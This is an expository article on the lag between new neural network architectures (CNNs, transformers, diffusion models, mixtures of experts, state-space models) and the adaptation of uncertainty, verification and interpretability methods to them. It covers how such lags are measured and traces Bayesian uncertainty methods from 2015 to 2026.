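# How long uncertainty, verification and interpretability methods take to reach new neural network architectures

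## The architectures and the three kinds of safety method

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. The architecture is the arrangement of the steps, meaning which numbers the network multiplies or adds and in what order. Two networks with the same architecture can do quite different jobs because their weights differ.

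Some methods for checking such networks estimate how uncertain an output is, some prove limits on the network's behaviour, and some explain what happens inside it. Many of these methods rely on details of the architecture, and the favoured architecture has changed more than once since 2012. After a change, somebody has to produce an adaptation, a version of the old method that works on the new architecture. The adaptation lag is the time from a stated starting event for the architecture to a stated event for the adapted method. Following the history of these lags requires a basic understanding of five architectures and of what the methods are for.

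### Five designs

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image. At each position, a filter measures how well the patch beneath it matches one pattern, such as a slanting stroke, and the result goes into the corresponding place on a new grid. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network for reading US postcodes. A filter in its first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels and is applied at 576 positions. It uses the same 26 weights at every position (25 for the pixels, plus a constant), whereas separate weights for each position would have come to 14,976. Later layers average neighbouring results, apply further filters to the averaged grids, and end in ten numbers, one for each digit.

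CNNs then received little attention for two decades. Mainstream computer vision had "largely forsaken" them until 2012, according to three pioneers of the field quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). That year, a CNN now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Its error rate was 16.4%, while the best in the previous two years had been 25.8%. By 2013, the vast majority of entries used CNNs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

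A transformer works on a sequence, usually text that software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Take the sentence "The cat ignored the dog because it was asleep". To process "it", the network needs material from elsewhere in the sentence, and the operation that fetches it is self-attention. From the vector (list of numbers) at each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at "it" with the key at every position, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If "cat" gets a weight of 0.7, the new material at "it" consists mostly of the value from "cat". Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write all this in one line:

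$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately by computing $\max(0, xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$. The $\max(0,\cdot)$ function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

Neither layer overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to that vector, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the input vector plus everything the layers so far have added:

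$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

(MLP is the feed-forward layer, and the equation leaves out a rescaling step.) It is a bit like a bank balance that comes with a full statement.

Recurrent networks, an earlier kind of sequence model, had to process a text one token at a time. A transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, which made it much faster to train. However, self-attention compares every pair of positions, so *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A thousand tokens need a million scores. People readily adopted transformers despite this. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, reports that most leading language systems used them by 2018, and in October 2019 *HuggingFace's Transformers* (2019) called the architecture dominant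 in language processing.

A diffusion model generates data, such as pictures, by removing noise in many small steps. In training, a program adds random noise to a photograph little by little until only static remains, and the network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new picture, the program starts from fresh static and runs the network repeatedly. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, March 2015) introduced the idea and showed why small steps help. If the noise added at each step follows a bell curve and is small enough, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, so the network only has to estimate a mean and a spread. The computation needed to make a picture is that of one network run multiplied by the number of steps.

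Diffusion models began producing high-quality images in June 2020, with *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). In December 2021, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reduced the computation needed by running the process on a compressed version of the image, and added layers that accept a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator of this kind, appeared in August 2022, so 2022 is a fair date for wide use. Text versions typically start from a row of masked tokens and can fill in several at each step.

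A mixture of experts (MoE), in today's language models, is a transformer with the feed-forward layer swapped for several parallel ones, called experts, plus a router that sends each token to a few of them. Imagine a token arriving at a layer with eight experts. The router computes a score for each expert and keeps the top two. If those scores are 2.0 and 1.0, softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The two experts run, the network adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream, and the other six cost nothing for this token. In symbols,

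$$y = x + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the chosen set, $g_i$ a weight and $E_i$ an expert. The attraction is size without a matching bill. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the figures for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 384 routed experts per layer, of which eight run for each token. It has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them at a time, about 3%.

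Li traces the idea back to 1991, but in the original form every expert usually ran on every input, which saved no computation. Routing each input to only a few experts came to very large networks in 2017 and to transformers in 2020. Mixtral, a model with eight experts and downloadable weights, brought the design to a wide audience around the start of 2024. In May 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) called MoE the dominant choice for scaling up language models.

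A state-space model summarizes the sequence so far in a vector of fixed size, the state, and updates it with each token. The update has roughly the form $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the current token's vector and $h_t$ is the new state. As *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out, the model has no direct access to earlier tokens, only to what survives in the state. If $A_t$ were always 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 12% of its original strength after twenty more tokens. In return, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

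S4, an early neural state-space model from late 2021, used the same update for every token. Mamba, from December 2023, computes the update from the current token, so a token can leave the state almost unchanged or replace most of it. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, reports that some large industrial models are beginning to combine state-space and attention layers, and suggests that state-space layers may complement transformers rather than replace them.

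| Architecture | Introduced | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1989 | 2012–2013 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 |
| Diffusion model | 2015 | 2022, for images |
| Mixture of experts | 1991; routing to a few experts in large networks, 2017 | 2024 |
| State-space model | 2021 (S4); 2023 (Mamba) | From 2024, mostly inside hybrids |

The right-hand column involves some judgement, the last two rows especially.

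These designs can also be combined, because they change different parts of a network. Attention and state-space layers move information between positions, whereas experts replace a layer that works on one position at a time. Diffusion is a loop around a network. The 2015 experiments used plain multilayer networks inside the loop, but a transformer works there too. For example, *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a diffusion language model made of experts, and *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes one with hybrid attention. Recurrent depth also changes the loop, by passing internal vectors through the same layers several times before a token comes out.

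### What the methods are for

Uncertainty estimation estimates how far to trust a particular output. The 1989 postcode reader already had a simple version. It accepted a digit only if the highest of its ten outputs was above one threshold, the runner-up was below another, and the gap between them was wide enough. Without this rule, the network got 3.4% of the 2,707 test digits wrong. Le Cun and colleagues reduced the error to 1% by rejecting 5.7% of the digits, but they tuned the thresholds on the same test digits, which makes the result look better than it is.

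Such a rule mixes two sources of doubt. Some of the images were ambiguous even to people, and more training data would not help with those. In other cases a network is unsure or wrong because it has seen too few examples of a certain handwriting. This second source is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. We cannot tell from the ten output numbers which source is responsible.

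Verification methods try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a set. The set is most often a small neighbourhood, such as all the images that differ from a given picture of a 7 by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. Robustness verification tries to prove that the network answers "7" for all of them. Testing images one by one cannot prove this because there are too many. Even if each pixel in a 16 by 16 image could take only two values, there would be $2^{256}$ images to test, or about $10^{77}$. A proof covers all of these and the infinitely many images in between. It does not show that "7" is the correct answer, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every image in the set.

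Interpretability is the study of a network's internals, meaning its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. A typical finding links some of those numbers to a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit that is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If changing the unit's value by hand also pushes the output towards or away from blue things, there is reason to think the unit represents blue. Without that second test, the unit's activity might only correlate with the concept and have no effect on what the network does with it.

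### Why a method can depend on the architecture

Verification is the clearest example. Suppose small changes to an image of a 7 can move some number inside a network anywhere between −1 and 3. After a ReLU, that number must lie between 0 and 3. A program can carry ranges like this through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "7" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the program has proved that none of those changes can make the network misread the image. For a CNN that consists of filters, averaging and ReLUs, the program needs only two rules, however many layers there are. One rule handles weighted sums, which include filters and averaging, and the other handles ReLUs.

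The same program can handle a transformer's feed-forward layers, since the original ones are just weighted sums and a ReLU. But attention multiplies a query by a key, and both vary with the input. If the query lies between −1 and 2 and the key between −3 and 1, neither rule gives a range for the product, so the program stops. Somebody has to write a third rule, which multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and takes the smallest and largest products (here −6 and 3), and then a fourth for softmax.

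The fourth rule is harder to get right than it looks. If two positions have scores between 0 and 1, each attention weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If the value at both positions is 10, the true output is always 10, because the weights sum to one. A rule that treats the weights separately ignores the fact that they sum to one and returns a range from 5.4 to 14.6. This range is valid but almost useless, and the next layer has to start from it.

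An MoE router adds another complication, because a tiny change in the input can change which expert ranks second, and the output then jumps. Herbst and colleagues note that the experts typically use a function other than ReLU, which itself contains a product.

Uncertainty and interpretability methods have similar weak points. A rejection rule for a model with ten outputs does not carry over directly to a model that writes a paragraph, because the latter produces a new list of scores for every token. Interpretability methods that attribute parts of an output to particular layers depend on the residual stream being a sum.

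A larger model of the same architecture requires more computation but no new rules. Vaswani and colleagues trained a base transformer in 12 hours and a big one in three and a half days, and the same equations describe both, so any rule for attention in the small one holds in the large one. In verification, extra layers usually make the ranges looser as well. The computation can be prohibitive. According to Barez and colleagues, training one current interpretability tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time. More computing power helps with that, but not with a program that lacks a rule for multiplication.

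The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) describes AlexNet as having the same architecture as LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s, "but much bigger". AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about 23,000 times as many as the 2,578 independent parameters in the 1989 network. But it also used ReLU where the older networks had used a smooth S-shaped function. This change matters little to somebody studying what the filters respond to, but it determines whether a method whose proof rules cover only ReLU can run at all.

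## How to measure the lag

The adaptation lag is a simple subtraction:

$$L = t_{\text{method}} - t_{\text{architecture}}$$

The difficulty lies in choosing the two events to date, because reasonable choices can give answers that differ by a factor of ten.

The lag for Bayesian CNNs depends on which earlier CNN we count from. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than one fixed value for each, so it can express epistemic uncertainty. In June 2015, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani) applied this idea to the filters of a CNN. The lag is 30 months if we count from the AlexNet paper of December 2012, but about 25 years if we count from the 1989 postcode reader, which was also a CNN.

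### When to start the clock

For most of those 25 years, computer vision researchers had little interest in CNNs, and so had little reason to add uncertainty estimates to them. Counting from an architecture's first paper gives the total time it existed without the method, while counting from the first leading model that used the architecture (AlexNet, for CNNs) gives the time people went without the method once they had a use for it. The second measure is closer to what matters for safety, but it requires a judgment about which model counts as leading.

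The lag can be measured without choosing a particular model as the starting point. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the start of the shift to deep learning to 2013, when LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference on the subject. Measured from that year, the Bayesian CNN's lag is between 18 and 29 months. *Citations Are Late* (2026) uses counts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. The share for recurrent models peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the share for transformers rose from zero to 47%. One could measure the lag from the point when the new architecture overtakes the old one in such counts. That is less arbitrary than picking a famous model, but it reflects what researchers write about, and companies may switch earlier or later. Citations would be a poor substitute for these counts, because the citation index in the same paper could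 not have registered the mid-2017 transformer paper until mid-2022.

A third possible start is the first model with open weights, which anyone can download. Many interpretability methods need the weights, so outside researchers cannot try them on a model that a company keeps private. For mixture-of-experts models, the choice of start greatly changes the measured lag. A method paper from January 2025, for example, would come more than 33 years after the original idea of 1991, seven or eight years after sparse routing reached very large networks, four or five years after it reached transformers, and about one year after Mixtral.

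The choice of starting date can also change a trend. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how old the newest model named in each medical paper was when the paper came out. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the spring of 2026, a trend of 0.329 quarters per quarter. They then recalculated the trend assuming that every paper had used the earliest release of each model family it named, and the age grew about twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

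When a method is newer than the architecture, it makes more sense to measure the lag from the method's first appearance. Gal and Ghahramani trace Bayesian neural networks to the 1990s, so in 1989 there was not yet much to adapt. Their own technique is newer. It relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and they had only just worked out how to interpret dropout as a Bayesian method, in another 2015 paper. The lag for that technique alone is less than a year, so the figure of 30 months applies to Bayesian methods as a family.

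### When to stop it

The end date of the lag can also be defined in three ways. It can be the date of the first adaptation, which is the earliest public paper that applies the method to the architecture at any scale. It can be the date when an adaptation first works on models of the size and kind in use at the time. Or it can be the date when the adaptation becomes a standard tool, meaning software that people use routinely without help from its inventors.

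Gal and Ghahramani presented the Bayesian CNN as a first adaptation, but it is debatable whether it was a working one. They ran their main comparisons with LeNet, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They also tried the method on other existing networks and improved on the best published result for CIFAR-10. However, the leading CNNs of the time sorted much larger photographs into 1,000 classes. The experiments also concentrated on classification errors and on overfitting, which is when a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network can make fewer errors without its uncertainty estimates getting any better at identifying the wrong answers. Someone measuring the lag until a working uncertainty method would probably choose a later date than June 2015.

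Other people could run the software straight away, though. The method ran in Caffe, an existing software package, and took no longer to train than an ordinary CNN, and the configuration files were posted online. So a usable tool can arrive before anyone has shown that the method works at full scale, and the three end dates need not come in the order given above.

Even a single paper has several dates. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. After adjustment for the year and how Gabashvili found the paper, models in preprints were on average 109 days younger when the preprint was posted than models in journal articles were when the journal received the manuscript. The two groups contain different papers, so this does not show how long any one paper waited. But a lag based on journal dates would be longer than one based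 on preprint dates, even before adding the time for peer review. The month of the first public version is the better choice for adaptation lags, because other researchers can use a method from then on.

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. People often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable, because they measured the time between different events. Three studies reached the same figure of 17 years but measured different parts of the process, a coincidence that *How long does biomedical research take?* also warns about. One of the three added up durations from separate studies of separate phases. One of those phases took 6 to 13 years, and including that range changes the total from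 17 years to between 17 and 23.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement may arise because citation indexes and people's memories only go back so far, which limits how long a lag anyone can measure. They also show that the assumed lag changes the estimated return on research. An earlier estimate of the health benefits from British cardiovascular research gave a return of 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return would be 13%, and with 25 years it would be 6%.

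The same mistake would be easy to make with neural networks. If the first adaptation to CNNs took 30 months and a working adaptation to some later architecture also took 30 months, the later architecture did better, even though the two lags are equal.

### Who was first

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that modelling a distribution over a CNN's filters "has never been attempted successfully before". Because of the word "successfully", this could be true even if someone had tried it earlier with poor results, and that person could fairly claim the first adaptation. Such claims are hard to check because the evidence for them is a search that found nothing, and the people making them benefit from being first.

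For a fixed start date, the earliest known adaptation gives an upper limit on the lag to the first one, because finding an earlier adaptation can only shorten it. If somebody found a forgotten Bayesian CNN from June 2014, for example, the lag from AlexNet would fall from 30 months to 18. But if we measure from the first paper on an architecture, finding a forgotten earlier example of that architecture would lengthen the lag.

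Some papers in this field may have been forgotten. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted safety papers by subfield in three databases. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results in a sample were relevant, but could not manage this for verification, which they called "elusive". They also note that much safety research appears only in preprints, or in blog posts and the comments below them, which makes reinvention more likely. People may well credit a method to whoever reinvented it, and so date it too late.

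### Architectures that are still waiting

If nobody has yet adapted a method to an architecture, that lag has no end date and can't be included in an average. Leaving out such cases biases the average downward, because they tend to be the slow ones. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that we know the lag is longer than the time elapsed so far, but not how much longer.

In an invented example, a method reached three architectures after 6, 24 and 30 months and has not reached a fourth after 36. The three completed lags average 20 months. But the fourth lag will be more than 36 months, so the average of all four must be more than $(6+24+30+36)/4 = 24$ months.

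The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool for survival times in medicine, makes use of the unfinished case. It estimates the share of cases still waiting after time $t$ as

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is a time at which some case finished, $d_i$ is how many finished then, and $n_i$ is how many were still waiting just before. The fourth architecture counts towards $n_i$ at every step:

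| Month | Waiting just before | Finished | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 = 75% |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 75% × 2/3 = 50% |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |

The median lag is 24 months, the time at which the share falls to half. The method gives a median rather than an average because nobody knows how long the last case will take.

Comparing 20 with 24 slightly overstates the advantage of the survival estimate, because 20 is an average and 24 is a median, and the median of the three finished cases alone is also 24. Adding a fifth architecture that is also still waiting at 36 months shows the difference more clearly. The average of the finished cases is still 20 months and their median is still 24, but the survival estimate now has 60% waiting after 24 months and 40% after 30, so its median rises to 30.

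Morris and colleagues' review includes an Australian study that followed research projects from ethical approval to first publication. The table gives a range for how long this took, with an upper end of 5.7 years for projects with positive results. For projects with negative or inconclusive results, the upper end is infinity, presumably because too many of them were still unpublished when the study ended.

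Unfinished cases can also produce a false trend. Mamba appeared in December 2023, so in December 2026 its finished lags can be no longer than 36 months, while those for the 1989 CNN can be as long as 37 years. A plot of finished lags against architecture dates would probably slope downwards even if researchers had not become any faster.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks how scientists take up language models and then drop them, and it had to account for unfinished cases. Trišović could date the peak in use for 57 of 62 models. The paper leaves out models whose use was still rising, so it treats its lifespans as lower bounds. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter climb to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. This trend weakened only a little when Trišović repeated the analysis with stricter limits on how long a model must have been observable,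 whereas it should have shrunk towards zero if it had come from unfinished cases.

The survival estimate also assumes that an unfinished case will finish at the same rate as others that have waited as long. That may be wrong for an abandoned architecture, because nobody is likely to adapt anything to it. Five architectures and three kinds of method make only fifteen pairs, few enough to look at one by one, and the individual dates are more informative than any average.

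### The nearest existing measurement

No published study appears to directly measure how long safety methods take to reach new architectures. Trišović asks whether models now change faster than scientific methods can settle, but leaves the question open because the data cover how models are used, not how methods develop. All 62 models in the data are also transformers.

The nearest thing to a measurement of this lag is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026), an audit of how far published evaluations trail the best language models. *Frontier Lag* searched an index of scholarly papers for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and admitted 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law or coding. For each paper, the gap is the score of the best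 model publicly available at the time of the test, minus the score of the strongest model in the paper. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The median gap was 10.45 index points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the papers improved at roughly two-thirds of that pace.

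These results depend heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, but those papers may be unusual in other ways, since medical papers give a date much more often than coding papers do. It seems safe to conclude that the typical paper is behind, but the size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of about four.

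The search also missed many papers. In a random sample of 9,379 papers from two broad topics, all outside the collection, 336 should have been included. Scaled up, that is nearly 4,800 missing papers, so the keyword search had found only about 60% of the relevant ones in those topics. The missing papers may not affect a median much, but they could matter a great deal for the date of a first adaptation, which a single missing paper can change.

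The audit does not measure adaptation lag. Its main result is in index points rather than months, and the index ignores architecture, so an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model with the same score count as equal. The papers in the collection test how well models perform applied tasks, not whether an uncertainty estimate, a proof or an interpretability tool still works on a new design. Gringras and Salahshoor mention possible causes of the gap, such as publication delays and the cost of access to models, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

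Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a little more evidence about the causes of lag in the medical papers they studied. They estimate, after adjustment, that randomized trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than those in other empirical studies. This difference disappeared among studies of models still under development, although only 22 trials fell into this group. The trials were much more likely to have tested a discontinued model in the first place, so the time trials take may not explain the difference. A long lag therefore need not mean that the work was slow, and the 30 months between AlexNet and the Bayesian CNN may include many months in which hardly anyone was working on the problem.

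## Uncertainty estimation from convolutional networks to mixture of experts

The Bayesian CNN of June 2015 used Monte Carlo dropout, which is still a common baseline for newer uncertainty methods. Dropout began as a training technique. It switches off a random selection of the network's units (the individual numbers inside it), often half, each time the network processes an example, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input several times with different units switched off, and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

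Suppose five runs on one photograph give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 that it shows a cat. The mean, 0.7, is the network's answer. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\frac{0.2^2+0^2+0.1^2+(-0.3)^2+0^2}{5}=0.028$$

If all five runs had given 0.7, the mean would be the same but the variance would be zero. Researchers usually attribute a consistent 0.7 to an ambiguous photograph, and a mean of 0.7 from scattered runs to a network trained on too few similar photographs. The variance is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

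### Convolutional networks

A Bayesian CNN needs a probability distribution over its filters, so it has to apply dropout after its convolution layers. AlexNet and most of the CNNs that followed it up to 2015 used dropout only in their last few layers, because using it after the convolution layers increased test error.

Gal and Ghahramani traced these mistakes to a shortcut. People ran the whole network once, with every unit on and the weights scaled down to compensate, instead of averaging many random runs. The two procedures had given almost the same results in ordinary networks, but not in CNNs. Gal and Ghahramani suspected the pooling layers, which often keep only the largest of several neighbouring numbers. Say two neighbouring numbers are both 10, and dropout removes each of them half the time. At least one survives in three runs out of four, so the average result is 7.5. The shortcut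 halves both numbers before pooling, which gives 5.

A LeNet with dropout after every layer did very badly when it was tested the usual way, with a single run and dropout switched off. When Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on and averaged 50 runs of the same trained network, it beat every other version they compared. They also showed that dropout after a convolution amounts to drawing the filter from a probability distribution, although a crude one. A convolution is equivalent to a matrix multiplication in which each row holds one patch of the image, and switching off a filter's output at a patch has the same effect as setting the filter to zero there.

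The gains on stronger networks were small. Averaging 100 runs reduced the error of the best existing network tested on CIFAR-10 from 7.95% to 7.71%, and it brought no improvement on ImageNet. Averaging also multiplies the computation by the number of runs, though about 20 runs were enough for a clear improvement on CIFAR-10. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation.

### Transformers

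Monte Carlo dropout can run on a transformer almost unchanged, because the original transformer already used dropout in training. Other Bayesian methods needed more work. *Bayesian Layers* (Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues) contains the earliest Bayesian transformer among the works cited in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). *Bayesian Layers* first appeared in December 2018, 18 months after the transformer. It describes a software library that lets a programmer swap an ordinary layer for one with random weights, and one of its demonstrations was a transformer for machine translation.

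Attention was one difficulty because adding random noise directly to its weights would stop them summing to one. *Bayesian Attention Modules* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2020) solved this by drawing random positive numbers and rescaling them to sum to one. Its tests included translation and answering questions about images.

Language model output was a bigger problem because it comes with a separate list of probabilities for every token, and these have to be combined. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens, the obvious approach, can make a longer sentence look less certain even when the model was surer of every token. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, while five tokens at 0.8 each give 0.33. In February 2020, Malinin and Gales's *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* developed uncertainty measures for whole sequences and tested them on translation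 and speech recognition, using ensembles (several separately trained copies of a model).

Free text adds another difficulty, because different sentences can mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, with "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. The entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 1.09 if we count these as three different answers, but 0.61 if we group the first two. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) cites Malinin and Gales alongside newer methods that ask a model for its confidence, check several answers for consistency or use the model's internal states.

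A recurrent network that writes paragraphs has the same problem with synonyms as a transformer, so it would be misleading to count the years until semantic entropy as a lag caused by the transformer. The problem came to matter because transformers made free text good enough for people to rely on.

As language models became too large for most researchers to retrain, some applied Bayesian methods to small add-ons instead of the whole model. Developers often adapt a large model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Bayesian LoRA (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, August 2023) puts a probability distribution over only the extra weights.

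It does so with the Laplace approximation, an older technique that also appears in most of the work on diffusion models and mixtures of experts. The technique takes a trained network and measures how quickly its training error grows as a weight moves away from its trained value. Each weight gets a bell curve of plausible values, which is narrower when the error grows faster because the data then determine the weight more precisely. For a single weight, the variance is one divided by the curvature of the error, so a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01. The technique requires no retraining, but the full calculation needs a curvature for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large model.

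### Diffusion models

In a diffusion model, an early error changes the input to every later denoising step. *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for tracking uncertainty through the whole denoising process. It appeared in October 2023, 40 months after diffusion models began producing high-quality images and 14 months after the release of Stable Diffusion.

BayesDiff applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of the network, which gives a variance for each pixel of the noise that the network predicts. In a common version of the process, one denoising step is

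$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t-b_t\,\epsilon_t+\text{fresh noise}$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers. The variance of each pixel in the next image is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1})=a_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)-2a_tb_t\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\epsilon_t)+b_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_t)+\beta_t$$

where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the fresh noise.

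The network computes $\epsilon_t$ from $x_t$, so errors in the two are related, and their covariance can greatly change the result. For example, if $a_t$, $b_t$ and both variances are 1 and we ignore the fresh noise, the new variance is 2 if the errors are unrelated, 0 if they always match and 4 if they are always opposite. The covariance is the hardest term to calculate because it depends on how the network responds to slightly different images, so no simple formula gives it. BayesDiff estimates it by running the network on ten or more such images at every step. With 50 steps and ten images, that is 500 extra runs for one picture.

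Kou and colleagues also made a faster version that tracks the network's uncertainty at only some steps. In a test with 96 images, it was about five times as fast as the full method, and the images that the full method had rated most uncertain still had high uncertainty. At the setting they used for most experiments, generating an image with its uncertainty estimate took at most twice as long as generating the image alone.

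BayesDiff then used the total uncertainty to rank 5,000 pictures from one ImageNet model and 80 from Stable Diffusion. The method was good at filtering out pictures with cluttered backgrounds. People were using Stable Diffusion widely at the time, so it is fair to call BayesDiff a working adaptation. However, clutter is an imperfect sign of error, since real photographs can be cluttered too.

*Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (Berry, Brando and Meger, June 2024) presented DECU, a method that measures how much five diffusion models in an ensemble disagree. Training one such model on ImageNet takes about 35 days on a single high-end processor of the period. Berry and colleagues therefore kept an existing network fixed and trained only the layer that reads the class label, once for each member of the ensemble. This reduced the weights to train from 456 million to 512,000 and the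 training time by 87%.

To make a picture, one member of the ensemble removes noise up to a chosen step, and then all five continue separately from the same image. With $M$ members, DECU computes the disagreement from the distance $D_{ij}$ between the next images that members $i$ and $j$ predict:

$$\hat I=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}e^{-D_{ij}}\right)$$

The result ranges from zero, when all five agree and every distance is zero, to $\ln 5$, about 1.61, when they are all far apart. Over many steps, small differences grow until the five images have little in common, so the result approaches 1.61 whether the original disagreement was large or small. Berry and colleagues avoid this by measuring right after the split.

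They tested whether the score identifies classes with too little training data. They trained the ensemble on one picture per class for 100 of the ImageNet classes, ten for another 100, a hundred for another 100, and about 1,300 for the other 700. Average uncertainty was higher for the classes with fewer pictures, as it should be. But the five members share everything except the label layer, so they can't disagree about a mistake that comes entirely from the shared part.

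Other methods appeared around the same time or later. Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to generate weights for the diffusion model, Shu and Farimani (2024) perturbed the weights directly, and Jazbec and colleagues (2025) again used a Laplace approximation on the last layer. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that many existing methods are unreliable because they mix epistemic uncertainty with the ordinary randomness of generating a picture. In BayesDiff, for example, the $\beta_t$ term would be there even if the network were perfect. This may explain why Berry and colleagues, eight months after BayesDiff, could call DECU the first method for epistemic uncertainty in image generators of this type.

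Gupta and colleagues' own method, FLARE, dates from February 2026. It holds the random noise fixed and adds up only the variation from uncertainty about the weights. It also uses a random sample of weights from the whole network instead of only the last layer's, because they found that the last layer misses uncertainty that arises earlier. In one demonstration, the training data formed nine separate clusters, and a poor model sometimes generated points in the gaps between them. BayesDiff gave these points low uncertainty, and FLARE gave them high uncertainty. FLARE looks like the better measure of epistemic uncertainty, but its main tests used synthetic time series, which are much simpler than the images in the BayesDiff and DECU experiments.

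### Mixture of experts

An MoE adds its experts' outputs together inside each layer and makes a single prediction, so, unlike an ensemble, it gives no separate predictions whose disagreement could be measured. Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, tried turning the outputs of the chosen experts in the last MoE layer into separate predictions. The predictions were nearly identical, and the error on ImageNet rose from 16.76% to 17.16%.

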